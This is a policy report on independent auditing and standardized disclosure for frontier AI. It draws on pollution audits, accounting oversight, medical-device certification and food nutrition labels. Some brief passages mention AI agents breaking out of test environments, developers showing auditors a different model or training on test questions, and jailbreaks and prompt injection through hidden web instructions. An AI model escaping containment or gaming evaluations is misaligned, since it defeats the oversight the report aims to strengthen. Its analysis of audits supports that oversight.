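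Critics of the European audits have mostly objected to the criteria. Some duties are easy to check, such as publishing a transparency report every six months. Others require "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, and there is no agreed way to measure how effectively a platform protects an election. The Commission's audit rules require platforms to give auditors the benchmarks the platforms use to judge their own compliance. Auditors may criticize these benchmarks, but on the vaguest duties they tended to check whether the company had a process and followed it, and paid much less attention to whether the process reduced harm.

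Some auditors also declined to reach conclusions on matters the Commission was already investigating. This avoided conflict with the regulator but left gaps where an outside opinion would have been most interesting.

The reports were also slow to appear. Platforms finished their first assessments of systemic risk in August 2023 but didn't have to publish them until the audits were complete, about 15 months later. A similar delay would do more damage in frontier AI, where a developer may have replaced the audited model before outsiders could read about it.

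It is hard to say how much the audits have changed platforms' behavior. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its paid verification badges, its advertising database and researchers' access to data, but it had opened its investigation in December 2023, before the first audits were due.

### Old faults in the new requirements

The table compares the two older requirements with Illinois and the White House Accord.

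| Requirement | Who decides whether it applies | What the auditor compares the company with | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | The employer, in practice | A fixed formula with no passing score | $500, then $1,500 per violation |
| Digital Services Act | The European Commission | The law's duties, some of them vague | 6% of worldwide yearly revenue |
| Illinois SB 315 | Thresholds for computation and revenue | The law and the company's own framework | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
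| White House Accord | Companies that choose to sign | Standards the companies have yet to settle | None |

Illinois avoids much of New York City's trouble over who is covered, because it uses revenue and training computation, which can be measured, although outsiders can only estimate the computation. From January 2027 large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Journalists and officials can then ask why a well-known developer is missing. New York City has no such list of employers that use hiring software, so a missing audit there is harder to notice. The Illinois list may be useful even if the state never collects the penalty for failing to file, which is only $1,000 a day.

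Illinois sets weaker audit criteria than New York City, which at least requires every auditor to calculate the same ratio, so readers can compare two employers. Illinois auditors will check each company against its own framework, and a company with a stricter framework is more likely to fall short. A developer that promises 3,000 attempts to misuse each model and makes 2,500 has deviated from its framework, while one that promises 100 and makes 100 has complied. If customers or investors read the audits as safety grades, developers would have a reason to promise less.

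State officials could reduce this problem by publishing guidance on what a framework should contain, but the Act does not require them to. The Act calls for the emergency management agency to recommend any changes to the law in yearly reports, starting in January 2029. By then, the agency may have seen only one round of audits, or none if the first ones are late.

In Illinois, every redacted audit report goes to the attorney general, so the state can look for problems without waiting for complaints. The attorney general's office will still need people who can understand the reports. New York City's department found one problem at the same companies where New York State reviewers found 17, and an impact ratio is much simpler than an assessment of whether a model could help with a cyberattack. Illinois has a way to pay for the expertise, since the Act charges large developers for the cost of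 administering it.

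## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditors

Illinois forbids making an auditor's pay depend on its findings, but it lets the developer choose and pay the auditor. Most private auditing works this way, including audits of public companies' accounts. This gives auditors a financial reason to please the companies they check. Other industries have decades of experience with this conflict of interest, and one Indian state ran a large experiment on how to reduce it.

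### From selection to renewal

When a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the conflict of interest begins before the audit. The developer can ask several firms for bids and choose the one that proposes the narrowest scope or is known for being lenient. The winning firm agrees to a fixed fee, so it keeps more of the money if it runs fewer tests. During the audit, it relies on the developer's staff for files and interviews, and pressing for more logs may strain the relationship. The developer then reads a draft, disputes the worst finding, and decides a few months later whether to hire the firm again.

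An auditor can be a little lenient at each of these points without taking a bribe or lying. It might take a manager's word instead of checking the records, or describe a serious failure as an "area for improvement". Other developers notice which firms are easy to work with, so leniency can attract new clients as well as keep old ones.

A ban on pay that depends on the findings covers only the fee for the current audit. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still believe that future work, or continued access to models, depends on a favorable report. Even a nonprofit that takes no money from developers needs them to share their next models, and METR has acknowledged this pressure.

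Guha and colleagues cite studies from several industries finding that audits are more accurate when the company neither chooses nor pays the auditor, cannot buy other services from it, and has no long relationship with it. They also describe two early AI audits that went wrong. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit, but it appears to have severely limited the audit's scope and let people read the report only after they signed a confidentiality agreement. Its competitor Pymetrics framed the questions for its own auditors and also lobbied for New York City's law requiring audits of hiring software.

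### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. The rules already included safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. But a proper audit at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, and plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 for an audit, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

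Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Their two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They left 240 plants under the old rules and moved 233, chosen at random, to a system with four changes:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
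- a central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, enough to cover the work;
- engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old rules, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, many of them just under it. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while repeat checks found that 59 percent did, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and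 reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to the new system attracting more honest firms.

The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

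Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes support one another. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements, and a plant could offset higher pay with a bribe. Repeat checks alone are weak if an auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to get hired.

This is strong evidence that incentives matter, but a pollution reading is easier to check than most of what an AI auditor would report. A second team can measure the same chimney a few days later and compare the number with a legal limit. A similar repeat check could not settle whether an AI company's safeguards are good enough.

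In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors to plants at random across the state, using software so that neither officials nor auditors could influence the match. Plants now pay a fixed price. India's national audit rules of 2025 include only part of this system. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules assign auditors at random. According to Mongabay India, however, companies can also hire their own auditors to check their compliance, and the rules do not address the conflict of interest created when companies pay their auditors.

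### Enron and the accounting oversight board

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron for 16 years. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. When an Andersen accounting specialist objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained, and in early 2001 Andersen removed him from the account. Enron went bankrupt that December, after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost nearly all its business.

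Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it put independent directors, rather than managers, in charge of hiring auditors. The lead partner on an audit must step aside after five years. A member of the audit team must usually wait a year before taking a top finance job at the client. But the company still pays the auditor and can keep the same firm indefinitely, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had asked Congress to make companies change firms regularly.

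The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit under the SEC that writes auditing standards and inspects auditors' work. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. Such a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the audited company's accounts are wrong, as PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte.

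For the four largest firms, the Big Four, the rate rose from 12 percent in 2020 to 16 percent in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). It reached 26 percent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. Smaller firms have generally done worse. PCAOB reported that the rate for all inspected firms was 46 percent in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024.

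The sudden improvement at the Big Four may not be real. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the board for 12 years, calculates that the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14 to 17 percent in 2025. He estimates that chance alone would produce such a large fall about once in 14,000 times. Since 2025 the SEC has cut the board's budget and staff and replaced all but one of its members. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed, but acknowledges that he is speculating about a confidential process.

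*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) gives 2025 rates of 34 percent for BDO and 33 percent for Grant Thornton, the next two firms. Inspectors therefore had not been lenient with every firm, but Kramer suspects that only the largest benefited. The board's enforcement also weakened. It brought 37 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 51, and its penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026).

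Studies cited by Guha and colleagues found that the board's inspections improved audit quality in the United States and abroad. A similar body for AI could therefore be useful, but its results would be hard to interpret if the government could quietly change how strict it was.

### The PIP breast implants

Auditors can also fail because the company controls what they see. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, relied on a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, to sell breast implants in Europe. TÜV Rheinland was a notified body, a private organization that a government has authorized to check medical devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body.

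TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, giving notice each time. PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. French officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, when they inspected the factory after reports of ruptured implants. About 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP's implants.

A German patient argued in court that invoices and delivery notes would have shown which silicone PIP was buying. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to read business records, test devices or make surprise visits, though they had to act on signs that a device broke the rules. The patient lost her case in Germany, but French appeals courts found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. A 2017 EU regulation now requires notified bodies to make a surprise visit at least once every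 five years.

An AI developer could mislead an auditor in much the same way, by showing a well-protected model during a scheduled visit while running another elsewhere. Records of computing use could expose this, as PIP's invoices might have exposed the silicone. Such records are most reliable if staff make them at the time and cannot edit them later. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight begins too late without such records and truly independent verification.

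### Changing who picks and pays

A government could copy Gujarat by assigning AI auditors at random and paying them from a fund that all large developers pay into. If ten developers each needed a $1 million audit, and a second auditor repeated a fifth of the work, the fund would need about $12 million a year.

Random assignment would be harder to arrange than the funding, because only a few organizations can examine a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms. A draw might assign biologists to inspect a company's network security, or give a developer's secrets to a group that also advises its competitor. Officials could deal with these problems by drawing separately for each specialty and letting a developer reject one auditor for a documented conflict of interest.

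Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including customers in high-risk industries and insurers. Insurers have a good reason to want accurate audits because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer can't lose more than the policy limit, so one that has promised to pay up to $1 billion has little financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $200 billion. Brundage and colleagues do not choose among these arrangements because there is little evidence on most of them. They do call for progress by the end of 2026, before the industry settles into having developers pay.

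If developers keep paying, rules can at least limit how much an auditor depends on any one of them. In other professions, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence. A firm that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay under 15 percent, and there may not be enough developers for several auditors to have seven each. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher limit. A firm could also stay below the limit by auditing other kinds of companies.

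The same shortage makes it hard to require cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. Many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer and still own its shares, which they may be unable to sell if the company is private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. A recent employee could still do a narrow technical job on a larger team if the connection is disclosed.

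### Accreditation and supervision

Accreditation would require auditors to prove their competence before signing an opinion. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic credential in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with additional ones for fields such as biosecurity. Training can make auditors more consistent. Guha and colleagues describe a study in which health inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about whether to cite a major violation, and a randomized trial found that training and peer review helped. But Gujarat's auditors were certified when they filed false readings, so a credential is not enough unless someone also checks the auditors' work.

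Brundage and colleagues want a body like the PCAOB to do that checking. It would set standards, inspect completed audits and withdraw credentials from firms that did poor work. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. The PCAOB reviewed more than 800 audits in 2022, but an AI body might oversee only a dozen a year and could examine them all. The proposal calls for several sources of funding, a board with many members from outside AI and auditing, and a role for more than one government in appointing the board, so that no single government or industry controls the body. The recent upheaval at the PCAOB makes shared appointments more attractive, though governments might struggle to agree on them.

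Executives at audit firms also want stricter rules, particularly for the White House Accord, which requires outside auditors but does not specify who qualifies. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships before work begins, and an independent review of each assessment's quality. She warns that a developer may press an evaluator to narrow an assessment's scope after the evaluator finds a serious weakness. She also wants the process to remain affordable for smaller developers.

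Another auditor openly makes the commercial argument in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), writing that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Gujarat's prices support this, since audits there sold for less than it cost to take the measurements. But both writers work for firms that sell audits, and strict qualifications could also shut out new competitors, so an independent body should set them.

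### Regulatory markets and California's SB 813

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a much larger role for private firms. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a system might regulate. Under their plan, the government chooses an outcome, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it. Companies must hire one of these regulators, which writes detailed rules, monitors its clients and penalizes violations. The government audits the regulators' results.

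Hadfield and Clark expect competing private regulators to build better tools than a government agency would, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions. A private regulator could also work in many countries by getting a license in each. But companies might choose the most lenient regulator, which would bring back the original conflict of interest. The government could prevent this by withdrawing the license of a regulator whose clients do badly.

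Judging a regulator by its results works if failures are common enough to count. A bank's regulator would have thousands of fraudulent transactions to learn from, but catastrophes are rare. If a lax regulator's clients had a 2 percent chance of causing one each year, they would still have an 82 percent chance of going ten years without one. Officials would have to judge the regulator by its methods instead, which requires much of the expertise that the plan was supposed to make unnecessary.

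Paying the private regulators is also difficult. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to compare two ways for a government to do it. The first is a bounty, which a regulator earns only when it catches a company behaving unsafely. In the model, companies can see how good a regulator's tools are, and they behave safely if the tools are good. A good regulator then has nothing to catch and earns no bounty, so it stops investing in its tools and companies become reckless again. The paper recommends the second way, which is to pay regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

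To use invented figures, suppose good tools cost a regulator $1 million a year and the government pays it $2 million. The regulator keeps $1 million if it buys the tools, or the full $2 million if it doesn't, unless officials discover what it missed. Buying the tools is more profitable only if officials would discover the failure more than half the time, so the government would still need strong investigators of its own.

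California considered a voluntary version of this idea in SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. As first proposed, the bill would have let the attorney general approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI developers. A certified developer would have gained a defense against lawsuits over injuries and property damage caused by its models. Supporters hoped this protection would persuade companies to accept outside standards without a mandate.

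The legal defense would also have made the conflict of interest worse. A developer would have been buying protection from lawsuits as well as a certificate, and could have got both most easily from the most lenient certifier. Victims might have struggled to win compensation even if the certifier had done poor work. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. SB 813 stalled in the state Senate in 2025, but the federal FRONTIER Act takes up the idea of government-licensed private verifiers.

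### Too few auditors and too much liability

CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) argues that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. The groups that could do the audits are small. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. If ten developers each needed a team of 12 for six months, the audits would take the equivalent of 60 people working full-time for a year, which might be the entire staff of METR and Apollo combined.

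Brundage and colleagues suggest forming joint teams from accounting firms and specialist groups, and training academic researchers to work on audits part-time. They think auditors could cover every frontier developer at the lower assurance levels, but not yet at the highest ones. If a law requires more audits than qualified people can do, firms will be tempted to cut corners, so they recommend publishing reports on the supply of auditors at least every quarter.

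A shortage of auditors also makes it harder to punish bad ones. Andersen's collapse reduced the number of giant accounting firms from five to four, and its clients had to find new auditors quickly. If only three firms could audit frontier developers, banning one might leave some developers unable to meet their legal duty to be audited, so the oversight body would be under pressure to impose a fine instead.

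Liability could drive away some existing auditors. A firm that charges $1 million for an audit might face a lawsuit for hundreds of millions if its report causes a developer's share price to fall, or if a model it approved causes a disaster. It could reasonably refuse to examine the riskiest models, which most need an audit. A developer could also sue outside researchers or close their accounts if its terms of service forbid the attacks they use to test its safeguards.

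Brundage and colleagues recommend a safe harbor, a law or company policy that protects people who test models in good faith. To qualify, testers would have to follow disclosed rules, report weaknesses responsibly, and not take or misuse sensitive data. The protection must be narrow enough that victims can still hold someone responsible. For example, a law could protect an auditor from retaliation by a developer over an honest finding, but leave the auditor liable to the public for signing an opinion without doing the tests.

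## How a nutrition label for an AI model would work

A developer could publish a nutrition label without waiting for a regulator's approval or opening its files to an auditor. But someone would first have to decide which facts belong on the label and how every company must measure them. Food regulators have already made those decisions for food labels, which are a useful guide to what an AI label would need.

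### What the food label fixes

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the American food label to 1973, when the FDA proposed a standard format. A 1990 law required the "Nutrition Facts" panel on most packaged food. Every panel lists the same main nutrients, in the same order and units, including the ones a manufacturer would prefer to leave out.

The amounts on a food label are for a standard serving, which the FDA bases on how much people usually eat. In 2016 it raised the serving of ice cream from half a cup to two-thirds of a cup, so the calories on the label went up although the ice cream was the same. A Tic Tac is nearly all sugar, but its label can list zero grams of sugar because one mint weighs just under half a gram and the FDA lets companies round amounts that small down to zero.

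The FDA also sets out how it checks a label. A laboratory analyzes a mixture of samples from 12 packages, and the food may contain at most 20 percent more fat, sugar or sodium than the label states. Finally, the label gives a reference value, because few shoppers know whether 460 milligrams of sodium is a lot. It lists that amount as 20 percent of the recommended daily limit.

The numbers on a label can still be wrong. Shen and colleagues report that 48 percent of the products the FDA randomly sampled in 1994 misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agencies responsible for food labels later stopped checking them by random sampling.

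### Filling the same roles for a general-purpose model

| Part of the food label | Possible AI version | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields | The same abilities, risks and training facts for every model | New abilities and dangers keep appearing |
| Standard serving | A set number of attempts, with set tools and a time limit | People use one model for very different jobs |
| Prescribed measurement | The same private questions, scored in the same way | Developers can train on questions they have seen |
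| Reference value | A skilled person's score, or a limit on danger | Nobody has agreed on limits for the worst risks |
| One layout | One page in a fixed order, with a copy that software can read | Each developer now uses its own format |

The serving size is probably the hardest part of a nutrition label to copy. One person may want a two-line answer from a model, while another leaves it working on a program overnight. A single standard run would misrepresent one of those uses. The FDA partly solves this problem for food by requiring some packages to list amounts both per serving and per package. An AI label could similarly give one score for a quick answer and another for several hours of work.

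If labels required a prescribed test, an outside laboratory would probably have to run it, because developers should not see the test questions, as with audits. The laboratory would also need to replace questions that leaked, which would make scores harder to compare from year to year.

For some risks, other models can supply the reference value. MLCommons, an industry group, did this in AILuminate, a 2024 test of how often chatbots give harmful answers. It grades each chatbot on a five-step scale, mostly by comparing it with a reference system. Such a grade helps a buyer choose between products, but the best model still gets a good grade even if every model is dangerous. A sodium limit doesn't have this problem because it is based on health research rather than on how much sodium foods typically contain.

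Fixed fields also go out of date. A label designed in 2023 would probably not have had a line for AI agents breaking out of their test environments, as several companies' models have since done. Regulators could add a line every year or two, but the label would become less useful if it grew too long.

### From dataset labels to system cards

The first AI nutrition label described datasets rather than models. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) proposed it so that engineers would notice gaps and biases in a dataset before training a model on it. In the paper's survey of people who work with data, 74 percent said their organizations had no explicit best practices for such checks.

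Their prototype had seven modules:

- basic facts, such as the file's size, license and share of missing entries;
- the data's origin and history;
- a description of each column;
- simple statistics;
- charts comparing any two columns;
- a statistical model that generates similar artificial data;
- comparisons with trusted outside data, such as the census.

Holland and colleagues tried their label on Dollars for Docs, a dataset published by the news organization ProPublica. They considered only tables with fewer than 10,000 rows, whereas frontier models are trained on trillions of words. Only the module of basic facts was compulsory, so two datasets could have labels with little in common. This flexibility suited engineers studying very different data, but it meant losing the fixed fields that make food labels easy to compare.

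Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets the same year, modeled on the documents that list an electronic component's characteristics and test results. A dataset's maker would answer questions about its purpose, collection and suitable uses. Holland and colleagues note that datasheets include more subjective information than their label, such as possible biases and suggested uses.

Later in 2018 Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards, which applied the idea to finished models instead of data. A card was meant to state, in a page or two, what the model was for, how its makers had tested it, and how its accuracy differed between groups of people, since an average can hide poor results for one group. Their examples were a program that detects smiles in photographs and another that scores comments for rudeness, which were simple enough for a short card because each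 did only one job.

That format was too limited for general-purpose models, so developers now publish system cards, which also describe safeguards and tests for dangerous abilities. These cards can be very long. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was about 120 pages. Each developer decides which tests to include, how to run them and where to put the results, so a reader comparing two companies' models on one risk may find that the companies used different tests or ran the same test in different ways.

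A long card can describe unexpected behavior and explain why a test result may be misleading better than a label could. A label would therefore work best as a summary on top of the full document. Holland and colleagues describe an earlier "Privacy Nutrition Label" by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft that sat on top of websites' privacy policies.

Software could fill in some of the fields. *A Solution toward Transparent and Practical AI Regulation* (Si, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that reads an open-source AI application's code and documents and produces a privacy label. About 81 percent of its entries were correct, and it did much better than the developers' own privacy notices. This approach would be difficult to use on a closed frontier model, because outsiders can't see its code and weights.

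### What state transparency reports contain

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the California and New York reports identical, and Illinois requires the same fields in its report. All three laws also require companies to send some information only to the state.

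| Information | Which frontier developers | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Website and a way for people to contact the developer | All | Public |
| Release date, languages and types of output | All | Public |
| Intended uses and general restrictions on use | All | Public |
| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | Large | Public |
| How far outside evaluators were involved | Large | Public |
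| Other steps taken under the company's safety framework | Large | Public |
| Summary of risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months | Large | State only |
| Serious safety incidents | All | State, which later publishes anonymous totals |

The basic facts would fit on an index card but would rarely help anyone choose a model, because the leading models support similar uses and languages. The risk summaries matter much more, but the laws do not prescribe any test, unit or scale for them. One company might publish 40 pages of results while another writes that its model "remained below our high-risk threshold", and both could be complying. Companies may also redact these reports on the same grounds as an Illinois audit report.

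In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislators call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They made the reports mandatory but standardized only the topics. A developer can meet the requirement by including the information in a system card or model card, so a reader may still have to search a long document for it.

The Illinois General Assembly's text goes slightly further by requiring large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to help people verify claims about models. Software could then collect every company's summaries automatically, but it could not compare a percentage in one with a written reassurance in another unless somebody also standardized their contents.

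Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and that the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. The Act does not attach the later date to transparency reports, so these appear to be due from 2027. However, a large developer's report must summarize assessments made under its framework, and Illinois will not require a framework until 2028.

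A reader of these reports would learn almost nothing about what a model was trained on, which was one of Marcus's main complaints at the 2023 hearing. California covers training data in a separate law.

### California's training-data law

AB 2013 has required developers to post a summary of their training data since January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI that Californians can use, whether free or paid, if the developer released or substantially modified it in 2022 or later. The law has no threshold for size, so it reaches far beyond frontier developers. It exempts systems used only for security, for flying aircraft, or by federal agencies for defense. The text, in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), lists 12 items:

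- who owns the datasets or where they came from, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- how the data serve the system's purpose;
- how many data points there are, which the developer may give as a range, and what types;
- whether they include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, personal information, or aggregate information about consumers;
- whether the developer cleaned or altered the data, and why;
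- when it collected the data and first used them;
- whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated.

These are fixed fields, but AB 2013 has no standard form for them. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) found that OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both described their data in broad groups. OpenAI's included public material, data from partners and information from users. An illustrator who reads both summaries can't tell which company used her drawings.

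A person who wants to know whether a document was in a model's training data would need what Shen and colleagues call membership access, which lets someone submit the document and find out. No current law requires this access. Testing laboratories could also use it to check whether their test questions had leaked into the training data. The training-data summaries AB 2013 requires are too general for outsiders to verify by questioning the model.

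xAI is trying to have AB 2013 struck down as compelled speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes the judge's reasoning that the law gives people information they need when deciding whether to use one AI model or another. On that view a training-data summary is much like a fact on a package, and the government needs a weaker justification for requiring it than for restricting political speech. xAI wants the strictest test, and argues that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect.

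The federal appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI, so developers must still publish the summaries. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could undo other disclosure laws. Such a ruling would also put a compulsory nutrition label at risk, although a line that gives a measured score might be easier to defend than one that requires a company to describe its methods.

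### Europe's two documents

The EU's AI Act splits disclosure between a private file and a public summary. For the private file, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to complete a model documentation form. The form covers the model's design and size, its inputs and outputs, how the company trained it, where the data came from, and how much computation and energy the training used. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can see the form on request. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter set of facts, without the computation and energy figures.

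On one line of the form, the developer must state how much computation the model uses to perform a task, and describe the task and the hardware. The task is close to a serving size, but each developer picks its own, so the figures are not directly comparable. The European Commission could fix this by specifying one task for all developers.

The public part is a summary of the training data. Shen and colleagues contrast it with AB 2013 because the Commission issued a template in July 2025 that every provider of a general-purpose model must follow. The template has separate sections for public datasets, licensed data, material copied from websites, user data and synthetic data. Large companies must list the top 10 percent of internet domains they copied from, by amount of content taken. They must also describe how they respected requests from copyright owners not to use their work.

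The European public can therefore learn more about a model's data than Californians can, but it has no right to see the model's size or energy use. California makes basic facts such as intended uses and release dates public, while the EU directs similar disclosures to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Companies may publish their European forms, and the code encourages them to consider it.

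### The label for health software

The US government has already required something close to a nutrition label for one kind of AI. In December 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services finalized a rule for certified electronic health record systems, which most American hospitals use. These systems often include predictive tools, such as a program that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. From January 2025, companies that supplied such tools with their certified systems had to give users 31 facts about each one, which officials compared to a nutrition label.

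The facts included the patients the tool was meant for, uses to avoid, whether it took race or age into account, how accurate and fair it was in tests, and how often the developer would update it. The fields were fixed, but the developer chose the measures of accuracy and fairness. For some fields, such as tests on data from elsewhere, the developer could state that no information was available, so a hospital could at least see that the tests were missing.

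In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements as part of a much wider cut to its rules for health software. The rule is still a useful model because it shows what officials thought a buyer needed to know. But its fields suit a sepsis warning tool much better than a general chatbot. The sepsis tool has one intended group of patients and one kind of mistake to count, while a chatbot's users may ask about subjects as different as sepsis, tax law and poetry.

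### A ten-line label

The label below is for an invented model, Alder 2, and its figures are illustrative. In this example, a standards body has already chosen the tests and limits.

| Line | Entry | Reference value |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Alder 2, version of March 1, 2027 | None |
| 2. Standard run | One attempt, standard prompt, can run code, up to one hour | Same for all models |
| 3. Training data | Public web pages, licensed books, synthetic text; collected to June 2026 | None |
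| 4. Training computation | 3 × 10^26 operations | State laws apply above 10^26 |
| 5. Programming problems solved | 65%, give or take 5 points | Experienced programmers: 80% |
| 6. Factual questions answered wrongly | 6% | Typical current model: 8% |
| 7. Help with dangerous biology | Raises beginners' success at harmless practice steps by 2 points, at most 4 | Limit: 5 points |
| 8. Attacks that beat the safeguards | 1% of single attempts; 63% of attackers who try 100 times | Typical current model: 2% of single attempts |
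| 9. Who did the tests | Outside laboratory for lines 7 and 8, developer for the rest | None |
| 10. What the label covers | Public chat service with safety filter 7, until September 1, 2027 or the next major change | None |

An ordinary customer would probably look at lines 5 and 6, while a journalist or an insurer might care more about lines 7 and 8. Line 2 serves the same purpose as the serving size on a food label, and the programming score would mean little without it.

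Suppose Alder 2's developer also licenses the model to a partner, which sells it under another name. Both companies test the same model on the same 400 programming problems. The developer uses a plain prompt, doesn't let the model run code, and counts one attempt at each problem. The partner makes three changes to this setup.

| How the company runs the test | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no tools, one attempt | 46% |
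| Prompt tells the model to plan and check its work | 52% |
| Model can also run its code and see the errors | 65% |
| Model gets five attempts, and one success is enough | 78% |

The last step is arithmetic. With the better prompt and the ability to run code, the model always solves 55 percent of the problems, never solves 20 percent, and has a 40 percent chance per attempt on each of the remaining 25 percent. With one attempt, it solves 55 + 0.4 × 25 = 65 percent. With five attempts, its chance of solving each of those remaining problems at least once is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92 percent, which brings the total to 78 percent.

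The developer would report 46 percent and the partner 78 percent. Both would be telling the truth, and each could defend its method. Many customers use a model without special prompts or tools, as in the developer's test. A programmer who can check the answers reliably can let the model try five times and keep the program that works, as in the partner's test. Someone asking for legal advice usually can't tell which of five answers is right, so the higher figure would mislead that person.

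Allowing more attempts raises a model's skill scores but lowers its safety scores. In line 8, an attacker gets past the safeguards in 1 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. A company could advertise that its model resists 99 percent of attacks, while a critic could reply that most attackers who try 100 times get through. Companies free to choose would have a reason to count many attempts when measuring skill and only one when measuring safety, so a standard label would need to fix the number for each line.

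The five-point margin in line 5 accounts only for chance in which 400 problems were in the test, not for any of these differences. A careful reader who saw scores of 46 and 78 percent with small margins would conclude that they came from two different models.

### Keeping the label up to date

A food company can print new packages when it changes a recipe, but an AI developer may change its product several times a month, and the change may not involve the model itself. Retraining or fine-tuning could alter any of the test scores on Alder 2's label. Weakening a filter would mainly affect lines 7 and 8. Connecting the model to a web browser could reduce its factual errors but also let attackers manipulate it with instructions hidden on web pages.

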